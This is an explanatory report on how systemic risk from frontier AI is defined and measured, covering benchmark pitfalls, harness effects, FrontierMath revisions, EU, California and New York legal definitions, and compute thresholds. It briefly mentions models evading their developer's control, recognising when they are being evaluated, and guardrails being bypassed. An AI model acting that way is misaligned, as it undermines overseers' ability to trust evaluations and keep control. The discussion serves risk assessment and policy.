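# Defining and measuring systemic risk from frontier AI as models, tests and threat definitions change

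## Background: frontier AI, benchmarks and risk thresholds

Systemic risk from frontier AI is the risk that the most capable AI models of their time lead to harm on the scale of a whole society, such as by enabling a cyberattack on many hospitals at once or helping someone make a biological weapon. People from finance also use the phrase for failures that spread through a connected system. The European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and the commitments that 16 AI developers signed at the 2024 Seoul summit all call for assessments of this risk but leave the method largely open. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code of practice under the EU act asks for state-of-the-art methods, but specialists do not yet agree on what those are. In practice, companies rely mostly on tests of what a model can do, and promise extra safeguards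 once the results pass a stated level.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. One example was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The same model writes software, operates a computer, proves theorems and finds security flaws.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a long list of questions on subjects including history, genetics and international law. A model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly, and random guessing scores about 25%.

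Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A training run of 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations. Developers know the figure before anyone has tested the model, which makes it convenient for lawmakers, and the EU uses it to help decide which models create extra duties for their developers. But it quickly becomes outdated as a guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that trend holds, a capability that takes 36 units of compute today will take 6 next year and 1 the year after.

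A threshold is a stated level of capability, risk or compute at which extra duties or safeguards apply. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, includes a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model meets this level. The version OpenAI sells refuses to write demonstration attacks on software flaws, and automatic checks can pause or stop a suspicious task.

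Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance, and it can have a very large effect on scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, which are the software connecting the model to the game. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its best score was 99.9% with a harness that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The standard harness had discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so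 the model had to work out the game afresh each time.

Journalists then compared scores from different harnesses. They reported 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's own coverage. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%. The standard harness suits ARC Prize, which wants one minimal interface that treats every company's model alike. Assessing how dangerous a model could be requires the higher score, because an attacker can choose the better set-up.

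### Capability, hazard, exposure and harm

Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves". One example shows the distance between the two. Take a model that can turn a known flaw in a piece of software into a working attack. That is a capability, and testers can measure it in a laboratory: on ExploitBench, a benchmark of exactly this skill, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% when OpenAI ran it without its usual safeguards. The capability becomes a hazard once somebody who wants to do damage can use it, say a ransomware gang with a version that does not refuse. Exposure is whatever lies in the gang's path, such as the hospitals that run the flawed software, have not installed the fix and can be reached from the internet. Harm is what follows if the attack works: cancelled operations, ransom payments, deaths. (Usage varies, and Jackson and colleagues apply "hazard"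 to the latent capability itself.)

The harm a model causes depends on its capability, whether the gang can get it, and how many hospitals have patched their systems, so a model with a middling test score can cause more harm than one with a perfect score. AI can make a single step of an attack more likely to succeed, let one gang attack more targets in a week, or enable novices to mount attacks they could not have mounted before. Which of these effects matters most depends on the scenario. Yet most company thresholds are based on capability, the first link in the chain leading to harm, because that is the part a company can test before release.

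### What changes from year to year

Frontier models are improving. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reconstruct a program's logic without seeing its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks on the first attempt and GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0%.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. Epoch AI explains that a benchmark separates models only in the middle of its range, because a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, while a good model and a superb one both score close to 100%. MMLU became saturated in about five years. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have stopped reporting the results.

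Other tests fail by becoming imprecise for the most capable models. METR, an evaluation group in Berkeley, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and too few difficult ones remained to set an upper limit. One of METR's researchers told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

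A threat definition states in writing who could do what harm with a model, and how much help from the model counts. Company frameworks use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" for help with biological weapons, where uplift is the increase in a person's chance of success from using a model. Jackson and colleagues think this phrase identifies the right danger but is too loose for anyone to enforce consistently, and they describe attempts to replace such language with probabilities. Any replacement moves the threshold. Suppose a company had counted any noticeable help to a novice, and now counts only help that doubles a trained biologist's chance of success. A model that was over the old threshold could be under the new one without having changed.

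Society's defences also change, so the same capability can carry a different risk a year later. If 400 hospitals run the flawed software this year and 40 do next year, exposure falls by 90% even if the model's ExploitBench score is unchanged. OpenAI argues that a model like Astra helps defenders find weaknesses faster but also makes those weaknesses easier to exploit. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, with signs that AI was finding flaws at scale. Such disclosures make hospitals safer if they install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws, but slower hospitals are left running software whose weaknesses are publicly known.

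### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, shows how fast this can happen. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet known in English as QbitAI, describes the benchmark's history. Epoch AI launched it with more than 60 mathematicians in November 2024 because older mathematics tests could by then barely distinguish the leading models. Those models solved fewer than 2% of the new problems. In July 2025, Epoch AI added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them, typically spending some weeks on a small piece of research and then condensing the result into a question that a computer can mark.

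The best score at launch was about 5%. Together, the models had solved three of the problems, but their solutions relied on correct assumptions that they had not properly justified. Epoch AI warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, put the best score at 6.3%, for OpenAI's o4-mini. The set has 48 unpublished problems, each worth about two percentage points, so the two scores differ by less than one problem.

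Fourteen months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems then in the private set. It also solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

But the test had changed in the meantime. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* shows that in November 2025 Epoch AI increased tenfold the amount of text a model could read and write for each problem. In January 2026 Epoch AI repaired two Tier 4 problems. One of them had a fault in its automatic grader, so Epoch AI had to regrade models' earlier answers. In a full audit that followed, AI models screened the problems and mathematicians checked the doubtful ones. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*,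 the June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

So the 5% and the 97.6% come from two versions of the test, run under different budgets. If no model could have scored on any of the 19 faulty problems at launch, removing them leaves three solved problems out of 31, or about 10%. The repairs therefore account for only a few points of the rise, unless early models were solving many of the faulty problems without getting credit, which seems unlikely given that they failed nearly all the sound ones. The effect of the bigger budget is harder to estimate. Epoch AI introduced it because models were hitting the old limit more and more often, and then reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Most of the rise is surely real progress, but readers need the changelog to establish that.

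Even if a score of 97.6% is real, it measures performance on only one test. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, with a budget of $300 for each. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

### What a rising score can mean

A rising score does not by itself show what caused the rise. Models may have become more capable and, in some fields, more dangerous. The test may have become easier because of repairs, a larger budget, a more favourable harness or old answers in the training data. If the score is a risk rating or a pass mark, somebody may have changed the definition behind it.

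OpenAI had reason to worry that its models had already seen ExploitBench's historical software flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5% on the original, but only 39.0% and 5.5% on the newer flaws. Either the original overstated both models' abilities or the new flaws are harder, and the two results do not settle which. They do show that the original missed most of the difference between the models, since Astra's score was about a quarter higher than Sol's on the first version and seven times as high on the second. Neither version measures how many hospitals are open to attack.

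Measuring systemic risk takes several steps, each of which depends on the one before. The first is to define the risk and decide which models and companies the definition covers. Next come written descriptions of the threats, and capability tests that can still distinguish between the best models. Evaluators then need a common scale for comparing successive generations of models, an estimate of the harm that a capability would lead to, and a measure of how failures spread between systems that depend on one another. Only then can anyone decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Later steps don't correct an early mistake, so if the wrong threat is chosen, even a precise test will measure the wrong thing.

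A measure needs four properties to outlast several generations of models. First, its results must be comparable over time. FrontierMath Erdős is a good example because every model gets the same fixed problems and the same budget, and works without human help.

A benchmark score must also be linked to harm. Jackson and colleagues treat a score as a sign that a capability exists, but as poor evidence of how likely or how serious its misuse would be. They expect part of this link to become harder to establish because, as attackers build AI into their ordinary operations, researchers will find fewer attacks without AI for comparison.

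The remaining two properties are that a measure is hard to game and that outsiders can check it. At a workshop of 22 experts convened by Jackson and colleagues, participants worried about gaming, about models that recognise when they are being evaluated, and about companies that report too little or in forms nobody can compare. A proof in Lean, the proof-checking language that FrontierMath Erdős requires, has both properties to a high degree because anyone with the software can verify it. Most tests have to give up some of one property to get the other. Epoch AI keeps nearly all the Tier 4 problems private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from inspecting them for mistakes. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, discovered while testing its own models that the benchmark contained more errors than expected.

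## Choosing a definition of systemic risk

People use "systemic risk" to describe harms so different that a measurement that gives warning of one can be nearly useless for another. For example, an attacker might use a frontier model to make a pathogen that kills 5,000 people. Or 8,000 small lenders and payment firms might all use one cheap, ageing model to check transactions, and a faulty update might make it reject valid payments for two days. At an average cost of $250,000 per firm, the loss would be $2 billion.

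The pathogen is a systemic risk in the large-harm sense, which depends on the scale of the damage to society, however it occurs. The payments failure is systemic in the spreading-failure sense, because thousands of firms depend on a single model and fail together. A test of biological skill might give warning of the pathogen, but the payments model would appear harmless on that test because it is mediocre at everything. Its risk is visible in its customer list instead. Some events fit both senses, such as an AI-assisted attack on software that 400 hospitals share.

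### The meaning in finance

In its older sense, systemic risk is the risk that local failures set off others. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this sense from studies of the 1930s bank runs to a 1990 report for central banks that brought the idea into policy.

After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments asked the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, how to tell which banks and markets were systemically important. They worked with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, to produce *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009). It defines systemic risk as the risk of a disruption to financial services that is caused by damage to all or part of the financial system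 and could seriously harm the real economy. Even a collapse in share prices that costs millions of people their savings falls outside this definition unless it also disrupts a financial service, for instance because weakened banks cut their lending.

The report offers three criteria for judging an institution's importance. Size is the volume of services it provides. Substitutability is how readily others could provide the same services if it failed, a particular worry with firms that clear and settle trades. Interconnectedness is how much its distress would raise the likelihood of distress elsewhere. Small institutions can also be "collectively significant" if they get into trouble at the same time, and the 8,000 payment firms would be such a group.

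The three bodies did not expect these criteria to yield a sharp cutoff. A firm that hardly matters in good times can set off a panic in bad ones, so they warned that strict cutoffs could cause regulators to overlook threats. They also warned that very specific criteria would encourage firms to game them. Six of the countries that answered their survey declined to rank the factors, partly because they lacked a formal definition, according to the background paper to the Financial Stability Board's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions* (2009). By 2010 the criteria had changed, and the FSB was defining systemically important institutions by size, complexity and interconnectedness, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Identifying Global Systemically Important Financial Institutions* (2014).

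### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms and search engines, uses the phrase very differently. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks. Article 34 lists these risks, but the DSA doesn't define the term. The list covers illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to elections, public debate and public security; and gender-based violence and harm to public health, children and people's physical and mental well-being.

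Little of the financial meaning of systemic risk remains, because a platform can be a source of systemic risk without being able to bring down any other platform. The criterion is instead the platform's reach, which regulators can at least measure. Hacker and colleagues review critics who object that a list of risks without a core definition lets political pressure and negotiation with the platforms decide what the term means. Hacker and colleagues still prefer the list to the definition in the AI Act, because a risk stays on the list even when an old or unsophisticated service causes it.

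### Article 3(65) of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change this wording, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Nearly every phrase in the definition causes some difficulty.

Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so what counts as a systemic risk depends on how capable the best models are at the time.

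Hacker and colleagues find three ways to read "specific to". The phrase could refer to a category of risk, such as cyberattacks, but older models can help with those too, so hardly any risk would be specific to the newest models. It could refer to any capability that the best models have, including ordinary ones like writing text. Many risks would then qualify, such as discrimination and false statements at scale. Or it could refer to the level of risk, so that a risk counts if the most advanced models make it significantly greater.

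Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open formulation, but conclude that the level reading prevails. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, which comes in degrees. Recital 110, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act, links systemic risk to rising capability and reach. The Commission's guidelines are based on the assumption that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities.

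The definition's worst feature for comparing one year with the next is that a risk can drop out of it without getting smaller. Suppose that with only older models available, there is a 4% chance each year of an attack that shuts down a country's hospitals, and that the newest models raise the chance to 12%. The risk has tripled, so it is systemic. A year later, every cheap model can do what only the best could do before, and the newest models add nothing further. The chance is still 12%, but the risk no longer meets the definition because it is not specific to the most advanced models. Hacker and colleagues describe the same "moving target problem" for the models themselves, which can lose their classification when better ones arrive, even though their risks have not changed.

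The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A pathogen attack could therefore qualify through its effects even if the model had few users. Under a literal reading, however, 5,000 deaths would count only through their impact on the market. Hacker and colleagues propose reading "market" broadly, as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, and eventually deleting the phrase. Some broad reading is presumably right, because the narrow one would measure mass discrimination only by lost economic output.

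Finally, the risk must be one "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which runs from a model to the products that other companies build on it. If a model makes biased judgements about job applicants, so may every piece of recruitment software that relies on it. This part of the definition is the closest to systemic risk in finance. The payments failure fits it well, but the pathogen fits it badly, because an infection spreads from person to person rather than through a value chain. One can argue that the pathogen still qualifies because the capability may spread to every product built on the model. The EU's code of practice evidently relies on some such argument, since it names biological weapons among its specified systemic risks.

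### Whether high capability is enough

A separate rule, Article 51, determines which models count as having systemic risk, but it fits poorly with the definition because it does not test for propagation. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies if it meets "any of the following conditions". One condition is high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if it was trained with more than a certain amount of compute.

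Hacker and colleagues argue that high-impact capabilities alone cannot be enough to classify a model as having systemic risk, because a leading model with near-perfect guardrails would then qualify while posing no such risk. On their reading, the model must also present an actual systemic risk, as Article 3(65) defines it.

The text mostly contradicts them, since "any" means that one condition is enough. Lawmakers treated capability as sufficient evidence of the risk. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page gives their reasoning that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities", so a model with high-impact capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks". The guardrail example is also weaker than it looks, because users may bypass or remove guardrails, and Recital 110 includes that possibility among the influences on systemic risk.

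But Article 52 of the Act allows a provider to argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite meeting the capability condition. The best reading is therefore that a model meeting the condition counts as having systemic risk unless its provider proves otherwise. On this reading, regulators can start from a capability test. If Hacker and colleagues were right, regulators would have to estimate harm before any duties began, and specialists have no agreed method for doing so.

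The payments model shows the same mismatch. The Commission can designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models, taking into account factors such as its number of business users, so in principle it could designate the payments model. The provider would then have to manage the model's systemic risks. But the harm comes from a bad update, which is not a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, so under Article 3(65) the provider would have no systemic risk to manage.

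### Counting casualties and dollars

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines "catastrophic risk" largely by outcome and does not use the word "systemic". According to the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

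The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must be doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Information doesn't count if people can get it in much the same form from a public source other than an AI model.

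The definition thus depends on the cause of the harm as well as the outcome. The payments failure costs twice the required sum but falls outside the definition, because a bad update is not a weapon, an attack or an escape. The single-incident rule excludes further cases. If a model working unsupervised cheats 200,000 people out of $10,000 each, the total is also $2 billion, but a court might well treat the frauds as 200,000 small incidents.

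Some of this narrowness was a response to the bill's opponents. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), amendments merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk" and added the exemption for public information. The committee's synopsis gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths, omitting serious injuries, which the bill also counts. A chemical attack that kills ten people and seriously injures hundreds would therefore meet the bill's threshold but not the one in the synopsis.

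New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which meant death or serious injury for 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law uses "catastrophic risk" instead and lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 people. An attack that seriously injures 70 people would have fallen below the old casualty threshold but exceeds the new one, even though neither the model nor the attack has changed.

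The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Under both laws, property damage excludes loss of equity value, so a crash in a hacked company's shares wouldn't count toward the $1 billion threshold. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical". The Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act take effect on January 1, 2027.

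SB 53 also requires a state department to recommend updates each year to the definitions of "frontier model" and the terms for developers, but the review does not have to cover "catastrophic risk". Unless legislators amend that definition, its threshold of 50 people will stay the same while the models change, which at least makes assessments comparable from year to year.

### Thirteen categories

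*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) offers the broad alternative. It identifies 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources that contribute to it, based on 86 documents selected from 1,781 screened. The categories are loss of control, warfare, security, concentration of power, the economy, democracy, information, fundamental rights, discrimination, the environment, failures of governance, irreversible social change and harms to non-humans, including animals and AI that is capable of suffering.

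Uuk and colleagues adopt the AI Act's definition, but several of these categories would be hard to fit within it. This is because the researchers searched for academic work on AI that used any of a wide range of phrases, including "existential risk" and "societal impact", and recorded the risks it discussed without judging whether they were plausible. The resulting list is a good guide to what academics worry about and makes it harder to overlook a risk, but it provides no way to decide whether a risk is too small to count.

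*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, sorts the risks mentioned in the same Act into four categories: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety (including weapons), and harmful bias. Researchers can evidently start from one law and arrive at four categories or 13, depending on where they look.

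### Broad or narrow

The main argument for a broad definition is that a narrow one misses harm that builds up slowly. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and tend to be cumulative. Their examples include subtly manipulative political messages, which could together change an election result without violating any one person's rights.

Hacker and colleagues make a similar case about false statements by chatbots, citing error rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for its successor, GPT-4. If people ask GPT-4 twice as many questions, it gives 45% more false answers than GPT-3.5 did, and its better prose may make each one more convincing. Both models are now old, but the same arithmetic applies to any two generations.

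It is hard to prove that AI caused a slow harm. If trust in election results falls by ten points over five years, AI is one of many possible causes, and nobody can observe the same country without AI. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario, whom Hacker and colleagues cite, describe a "convergence problem" in which lawyers, engineers and social scientists can each identify systemic risks by legitimate methods and reach incompatible answers, leaving regulators no principled way to choose between them. Palumbo, whom Hacker and colleagues also cite, worries about how much political discretion such a vague term allows. These problems don't make slow harms unreal, but they make it doubtful that a fine for causing one would be upheld in court.

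A narrow definition is easier to apply. Investigators can count casualties, and a company can design a test for a named danger, such as help with a pathogen. But the company has to judge the risk before any disaster happens, and California's wording is also vague for that purpose because it doesn't attach a probability to "foreseeable and material". For example, a one in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people amounts to ten expected deaths a year. Companies could defend calling that risk either material or remote.

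Narrow definitions also leave out dangers that lawmakers foresee. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may later pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

How precise a definition must be depends on what it will be used for. The IMF, BIS and FSB made this point about banks, where an assessment might help decide whom to regulate, how closely to watch them or what to do in a crisis. The three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A large company can publish a few pages about a loosely defined risk at little cost, but a rule that kept a model off the market would need a much more precise definition.

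Hacker and colleagues make the most useful proposal. They would define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, and state separately which models carry duties and why, for example to spare small firms or to concentrate enforcement. A risk would then stay within the definition when better models arrived. Such a definition could measure sudden harms by casualties and financial losses over a fixed period. Failures that spread need separate measures, because dependence on a shared model can grow even when capability scores don't change.

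Slow harms could go on a list that companies must review regularly, but companies may neglect listed harms that trigger no further duty. The EU code already has this weakness. It includes risks to fundamental rights among its general types of risk but not among the four risks it specifies, and Hacker and colleagues are unsure whether companies will consider the general types it doesn't specify in practice.

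### Three cases under each definition

Besides the pathogen and the payments failure, the table includes a slow harm. Over five years, AI answers in search engines and chatbots contain small errors about candidates and voting, and public trust in election results declines without any single incident standing out.

| Definition | Pathogen, 5,000 deaths | Payments failure, $2 billion | Slow loss of trust in elections |
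|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (IMF, BIS and FSB) | Only if it also disrupts financial services | Yes, if the wider economy suffers seriously | No |
| DSA, Article 34 | Only if a very large platform or search engine plays a part | No; payment-checking software is not a platform | Yes, for very large platforms and search engines |
| AI Act, Article 3(65) | Yes, if the most advanced models raise the risk significantly | Probably not; the fault is not specific to advanced capabilities | Doubtful; newer models make fewer errors, though perhaps more convincing ones |
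| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, unless the model only repeated public information | No; an ageing, cheap model is unlikely to be covered, and a bad update is not a listed route | No; there is no single incident |
| Taxonomy (Uuk and colleagues) | Yes, under warfare | Yes, under the economy | Yes, under democracy and information |

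## Deciding which models and companies to cover

Even with a definition of systemic risk, regulators must still decide whose models to examine. They have to choose before anyone has fully assessed the risk, because a full assessment is expensive. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed choosing by training compute, distance from the best models, tested capability and company size.

### A fixed amount of training compute

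Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Both laws count later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Under Recital 111 of the AI Act, the total also includes compute used to generate synthetic training data.

The great advantage of compute is that developers know the figure earlier than any capability test could give a result, since they have to reserve the chips. According to the text in DATUREX's *Recital 112*, a provider should notify the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it.

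Outsiders find a model's training compute much harder to establish. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it cannot rule out. Where developers disclose too little, it often infers compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model with an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 could therefore easily have taken 0.7 × 10^25, which is below the EU threshold. The method is also circular for a regulator, who would estimate compute from test scores and then use that compute to estimate capability.

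A more serious problem is that the compute needed for a given capability falls roughly sixfold each year, according to Epoch AI's estimate. At that rate, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/6^t FLOP after t years, and it will fall below a threshold of L FLOP after log(C/L)/log(6) years.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so at that rate of decline a developer could match it with less than 10^25 after five months. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. Matching it would take less compute than the California threshold after ten months, and less than the EU threshold after a little over two years. If the compute needed falls only threefold a year, the three periods become eight months, 17 months and three and a half years.

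To keep its compute threshold for systemic risk at the same level of capability, the EU would have to lower it to about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two. Seven months later, the threshold would reach 10^23, the level at which the Commission's guidelines start to treat a model as general-purpose.

But companies also spend more on training each year, so a fixed threshold covers more models over time. France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Raising it would reduce the number of models regulators have to deal with, but it would also leave more dangerous capabilities below the threshold, so no single number solves both problems.

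Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large one's answers, makes it even easier to stay below the compute threshold. The small model acquires much of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. The law firm DLA Piper explains that the Commission's July 2025 guidelines add the original model's compute to the distilled model's total when deciding whether it is general-purpose. Under this rule, a company gains little by distilling its own model. The rule is harder to apply when a company trains on a rival's answers, because it may not know how much compute the rival used.

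Using a lot of compute to run a model also weakens the link between its training compute and its risk. Suppose a model below the training-compute threshold produces a working attack in 1% of attempts, and the attacker can check automatically whether each one works. With 300 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. The extra attempts use more compute but don't change the model's training compute, so it stays below the threshold.

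### Distance from the frontier

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the best models. Read literally, "match or exceed" covers only the leading model and its equals. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier systems more broadly, including any whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. They want independent auditors to examine the companies that build these systems.

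A relative line needs no updating, and it focuses on the newest models, whose dangers people have had the least time to discover. But it also drops models that are still dangerous, which Hacker and colleagues call the moving target problem. Suppose the best models first become able to help a novice make a pathogen in January. The one-year rule covers a company that releases an equally capable model in June, five months behind, but not one that does so the following February, 13 months behind, if the frontier has moved on. The later model can still help a novice make the same pathogen, and it is probably cheaper to run.

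The rule also always covers at least one company, even if every model is harmless, because the best model will always match the most advanced. If progress stopped for a year, more companies would catch up with the leader and fall under the rule, even though the most capable models had become no more dangerous.

A company can check its own training compute against a fixed threshold, but it needs its rivals' results to know how far behind the frontier it is. That distance also depends on whether the frontier includes models that rivals have built but not released.

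The compute needed for a given capability falls below a relative threshold even faster than below a fixed one. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, consider a rule that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects in its median scenario that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year. The relative threshold would rise at that rate while the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. A capability that initially needed exactly the threshold compute would need only about one twenty-eighth of the threshold a year later, compared with one sixth under a fixed threshold.

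### How many models the lines would catch

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models fixed and relative thresholds would cover in the years up to 2028. They first projected the total compute available for AI, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case. They assigned 30% to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that share between large and small models in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

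| Year | Total above 10^25 FLOP by year-end | Total above 10^26 FLOP by year-end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The gap between 165 models and 15 is smaller than it looks, because the fixed-line totals are cumulative while the relative figures count only one year's models. Subtracting each year's median total from the next year's gives about 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. By 2028, the fixed line would therefore cover about three times as many new models a year as the relative line.

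Kumar and Manning support their method by showing that its 90% intervals contain the counts observed from 2020 to 2023. This is a fairly weak test, since they used data from the same years to build the model. The 2024 estimate is a better test. The method estimated that 23 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and Epoch AI had found 24. However, Kumar and Manning had set the size of the year's largest model to match the data.

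No reliable public count for late 2026 seems to exist to compare with the forecast of 77. Epoch AI's count of 33 models, which dates from no later than mid-2025, had already reached the bottom of the forecast range for the end of that year. Adding all 22 uncertain models would give 55, above the median forecast of 45. The forecast for 2025 was therefore not far too high. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months.

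In August, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. Providers of general-purpose models have to publish these whether or not the model is above 10^25 FLOP, so the count is not limited to models above that threshold. The estimate of 20 missing summaries also leaves out older models that have until 2027 to comply.

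Epoch AI forecast about 30 models above the 10^26 threshold by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. Kumar and Manning forecast 24. Both forecasts draw on the same database of notable models, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts. The totals also depend on what counts as one model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one because the developer built R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every such version separately would have a much longer list.

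### Capability tests and Annex XIII

Under the AI Act, either compute or suitable tests can identify a model as having high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate other models after considering the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the training data, the kinds of input and output the model handles, how autonomously it works, the tools it can use and how many people and businesses use it.

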